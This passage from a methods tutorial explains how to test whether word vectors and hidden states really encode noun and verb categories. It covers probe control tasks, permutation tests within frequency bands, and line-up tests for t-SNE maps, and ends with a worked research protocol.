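High accuracy may come from the probe's own learning instead of from structure in the vectors. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, 2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the 45 part-of-speech tags, so that *cat* might always count as a preposition and *dog* as a verb. A probe can succeed at this *control task* only by memorising each word's label. They define *selectivity* as the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

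They tested probes on hidden states from the first layer of ELMo, an older language model built from LSTMs. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe's 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo, since the same probe could learn arbitrary labels almost as well. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0).

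In this experiment, most words in the test sentences had also occurred in the probe's training sentences, in other contexts. A word embedding has only one vector for each word, whatever the context, so the researcher can test the probe on words it was not trained on. The probe cannot predict a random label for a new word, so the control score automatically falls to chance.

When the word set is small, a linear probe must be tested on words it was not trained on. With 48 words and 512 dimensions, a probe can almost always fit any labels perfectly, so 100% accuracy on the training words is not evidence that the embeddings separate nouns from verbs. Different forms of a word also have to be kept together in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, the probe could classify *eggs* correctly because it was trained on *egg*.

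Even a fair probe may rely on a difference so small that individual nouns are hardly closer to one another than to verbs.

### Permutation tests

A *permutation test* gives the chance level for any of these measures and shows how far scores stray from it by luck. For neighbour accuracy on the 48 nouns, it works like this:

1. Calculate the score with the real categories.
2. Shuffle the category labels among the same 48 words, keeping six of each, and calculate the score again.
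3. Repeat step 2 many times, for example 9,999.
4. Count how many shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one. If there are b of them, p = (1 + b) / 10,000.

Shuffling doesn't change the vectors, so any peculiarity in them affects the real and shuffled scores alike. At k = 5, the shuffled scores would average 10.6% and typically fall within two or three percentage points of that. A real score of 20% would be hard to explain by luck, but a score of 13% could easily be luck.

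A small p-value rules out luck, but not a rival explanation such as word frequency. In the earlier example, the vectors reflect only word frequency, with a cosine of 0.2 between two frequent or two rare words and −0.2 between a frequent word and a rare one. On the plot, 18 of the 24 verbs are frequent, but only 6 of the 24 nouns are.

The cohesion gap between nouns and verbs is then 0.09. If we shuffle the labels among all 48 words, a gap this large appears only about once in 800 shuffles, so we would find a highly significant difference between nouns and verbs even though the vectors contain none.

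The solution is to shuffle labels within *frequency bands*. Labels move only among the 24 frequent words or among the 24 rare ones, so every shuffle still has 18 frequent verbs and 6 frequent nouns. In this example, every shuffled gap is exactly 0.09 and p is 1. The test now correctly gives no evidence of a noun-verb difference beyond what frequency explains.

With real words, the frequency bands should be narrow, but each needs both nouns and verbs. A band of only verbs contributes nothing, because shuffling identical labels changes nothing. If every verb on a plot is more frequent than every noun, no shuffle can distinguish grouping by category from grouping by frequency, and the researcher needs a different set of words.

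Different forms of one word, such as the six forms of *go* on the first child-speech map, should also move together. Treating them as independent words would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

### What two studies found

A 2018 study of networks trained on about 5 million words of speech to American children measured categories as well as mapping them. The researchers used a similarity threshold to classify pairs of 720 nouns as "same category" or not, as in the 2021 study of children's speech, so guessing would score 50%. At the best threshold, the average score over ten networks of each kind was 70.0% for simple recurrent networks, 73.4% for LSTMs and 73.7% for skip-gram, a word2vec model that predicts the surrounding words from the one in the middle.

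These scores are well above 50%, but the categories they measure are loose. If the 29 categories were equally large and the success rates for same-category and different-category pairs were both 73%, only about one in 12 of the pairs judged "same category" would actually belong to the same category, because different-category pairs are far more common. Scores also varied greatly by category, from just over 90% for days of the week to barely above 50% for words such as *noon* and *minute*.

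The researchers assumed that an untrained network would score 50%. That is right for skip-gram, whose vectors are word embeddings. For the recurrent networks, the researchers averaged hidden states, so Plate's warning applies and an untrained network might well score above 50%.

A single category score reveals little about the rest of the structure. The LSTM and skip-gram models had nearly identical scores, but their word similarities had a correlation of only 0.28. Skip-gram tended to group words by situation, so *snow* was near *white* and *melt*.

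Their t-SNE map placed kitchen and bathroom words away from other household words. The researchers interpreted this as a difference in how people use those objects, but noted that the arrangement did not reliably reappear when they reran t-SNE. The category scores avoid this problem because they don't depend on t-SNE.

In their October 2026 study, Frank and colleagues ran a permutation test alongside their map. For each of three training runs, they shuffled the category labels 5,000 times and marked the range containing the middle 95% of the shuffled cohesion gaps. A category with no structure has a 2.5% chance of landing above this range. With ten such categories, the chance that at least one lands above it is 22%, so a single success would mean little. Nine out of ten is strong evidence that the categories and the vectors are related.

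The test is more informative than the map, because the map leaves out nouns without close neighbours. Frank and colleagues explain that the vectors of many words had hardly changed from their random starting values. Leaving these words out makes the map easier to read but hides how much of the vocabulary the model failed to organise.

Frank and colleagues describe shuffling labels but do not describe using frequency bands. Frequency could matter because the embeddings of rare words stay closer to their starting values, and some categories probably contain more rare words than others.

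Word2vec matched people's ratings of how related two nouns are better than the video model did. But the video model's similarities still matched the ratings to some extent after Frank and colleagues controlled for word2vec, so the pictures contributed something that the text did not. Testing whether the pictures also improved the categories would require calculating the cohesion gaps for the word2vec vectors too.

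### The line-up test

*Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics* (Buja, Cook and colleagues, 2009) describes a way to turn looking at a plot into a statistical test, modelled on a police line-up. A computer makes 19 plots from data without the structure in question and hides the real plot among them. A viewer who has never seen the real plot then picks the one that looks most different. If the real data lack that structure too, the chance of picking the real plot is 1 in 20, so a correct choice has a p-value of 0.05.

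Several viewers make the test stronger. If five people choose independently, the probability that three or more pick the real plot by luck is about 0.1%. But they all see the same 20 plots, and one decoy may look odd to everyone. *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015) therefore adjusts the calculation for this dependence.

Viewers may fail to find the real plot because it displays the data's structure badly. Their failure therefore does not show that the data lack structure, as Wickham, Cook and colleagues (2010) point out in *Graphical inference for infovis*.

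An example in Buja and colleagues' paper shows why decoys are useful. The researchers took measurements of 3,571 genes in each of 72 leukaemia patients and searched for the view of the data that best separated three types of the disease. When they shuffled the patients' labels and repeated the search, most of the resulting plots also showed separate groups. The real plot had the clearest separation, but someone who saw it alone would have overestimated how remarkable it was.

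t-SNE doesn't use the labels, so for a coloured word map the computer can leave the points where they are and shuffle only the colours, within frequency bands. The viewer looks for the panel in which the colours are best separated. This mostly repeats the permutation test with a person in place of a formula, and *Utilizing Distance Metrics on Lineups to Examine What People Read* (2014) notes that nobody would use a line-up in practice where an ordinary test is available.

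A line-up of grey maps is more useful because it tests whether the points form visible groups at all, without anyone having to define beforehand what a group looks like. To make each decoy, the computer shuffles the vectors' values among the words, separately for each dimension, then runs t-SNE with the same settings as for the real vectors. The shuffling keeps the range of values in every dimension but destroys any groups. If viewers can't pick out the real map, its clumps are no more striking than those t-SNE makes from shuffled vectors.

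For averaged hidden states like Elman's, the decoy trees should come from 19 untrained networks that have processed the same text. If a viewer can't tell the trained network's tree from the decoys, that confirms Plate's suspicion.

### A protocol for the noun-verb claim

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a network trained on one child's language input has learned to distinguish nouns from verbs. The following order of work guards against the main problems:

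1. **Fix the words and the measure.** Before looking at any vectors, choose the words by a rule, such as every word that a tagging program classifies as a noun or a verb at least 90% of the time. Keep one form of each word. Write down the distance, the value of k, the frequency bands and the result that would count against the claim.
2. **Train several networks.** Use the same text and different random seeds, for example ten. Report every result, since a single network may be unusually good or bad.
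3. **Score the original vectors.** Calculate neighbour accuracy, averaged separately for nouns and verbs, along with the cohesion gap. Run the permutation test within frequency bands.
4. **Score the untrained networks.** Word embeddings should come out at chance, and if they don't, there is probably a mistake in the code. For hidden states, this score is the real baseline.
5. **Score a table of counts.** Count the neighbouring words in the same text and apply the same measures to the same nouns and verbs.
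6. **Draw the map last.** Show it first in a grey line-up to people who haven't seen it, then publish it in colour with the scores in the caption.

Suppose that neighbour accuracy is 92% to 94% for the ten trained networks, 50% for the untrained ones, 58% on average when the labels are shuffled within frequency bands, and 91% for the counts. The 58% shows that frequency alone produces some of the grouping, but far from all of it. The networks have learned the difference between nouns and verbs, and one child's input is evidently enough for this. But they do only slightly better than the counts, so the result would not support a claim that they organise words in a way simpler methods can't.

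If the counts scored 70% instead, the case that the network adds something would be stronger, though the researcher would first have to try other ways of counting. If the trained networks scored 60%, frequency would explain nearly everything, even if the map clearly separated red points from blue ones.
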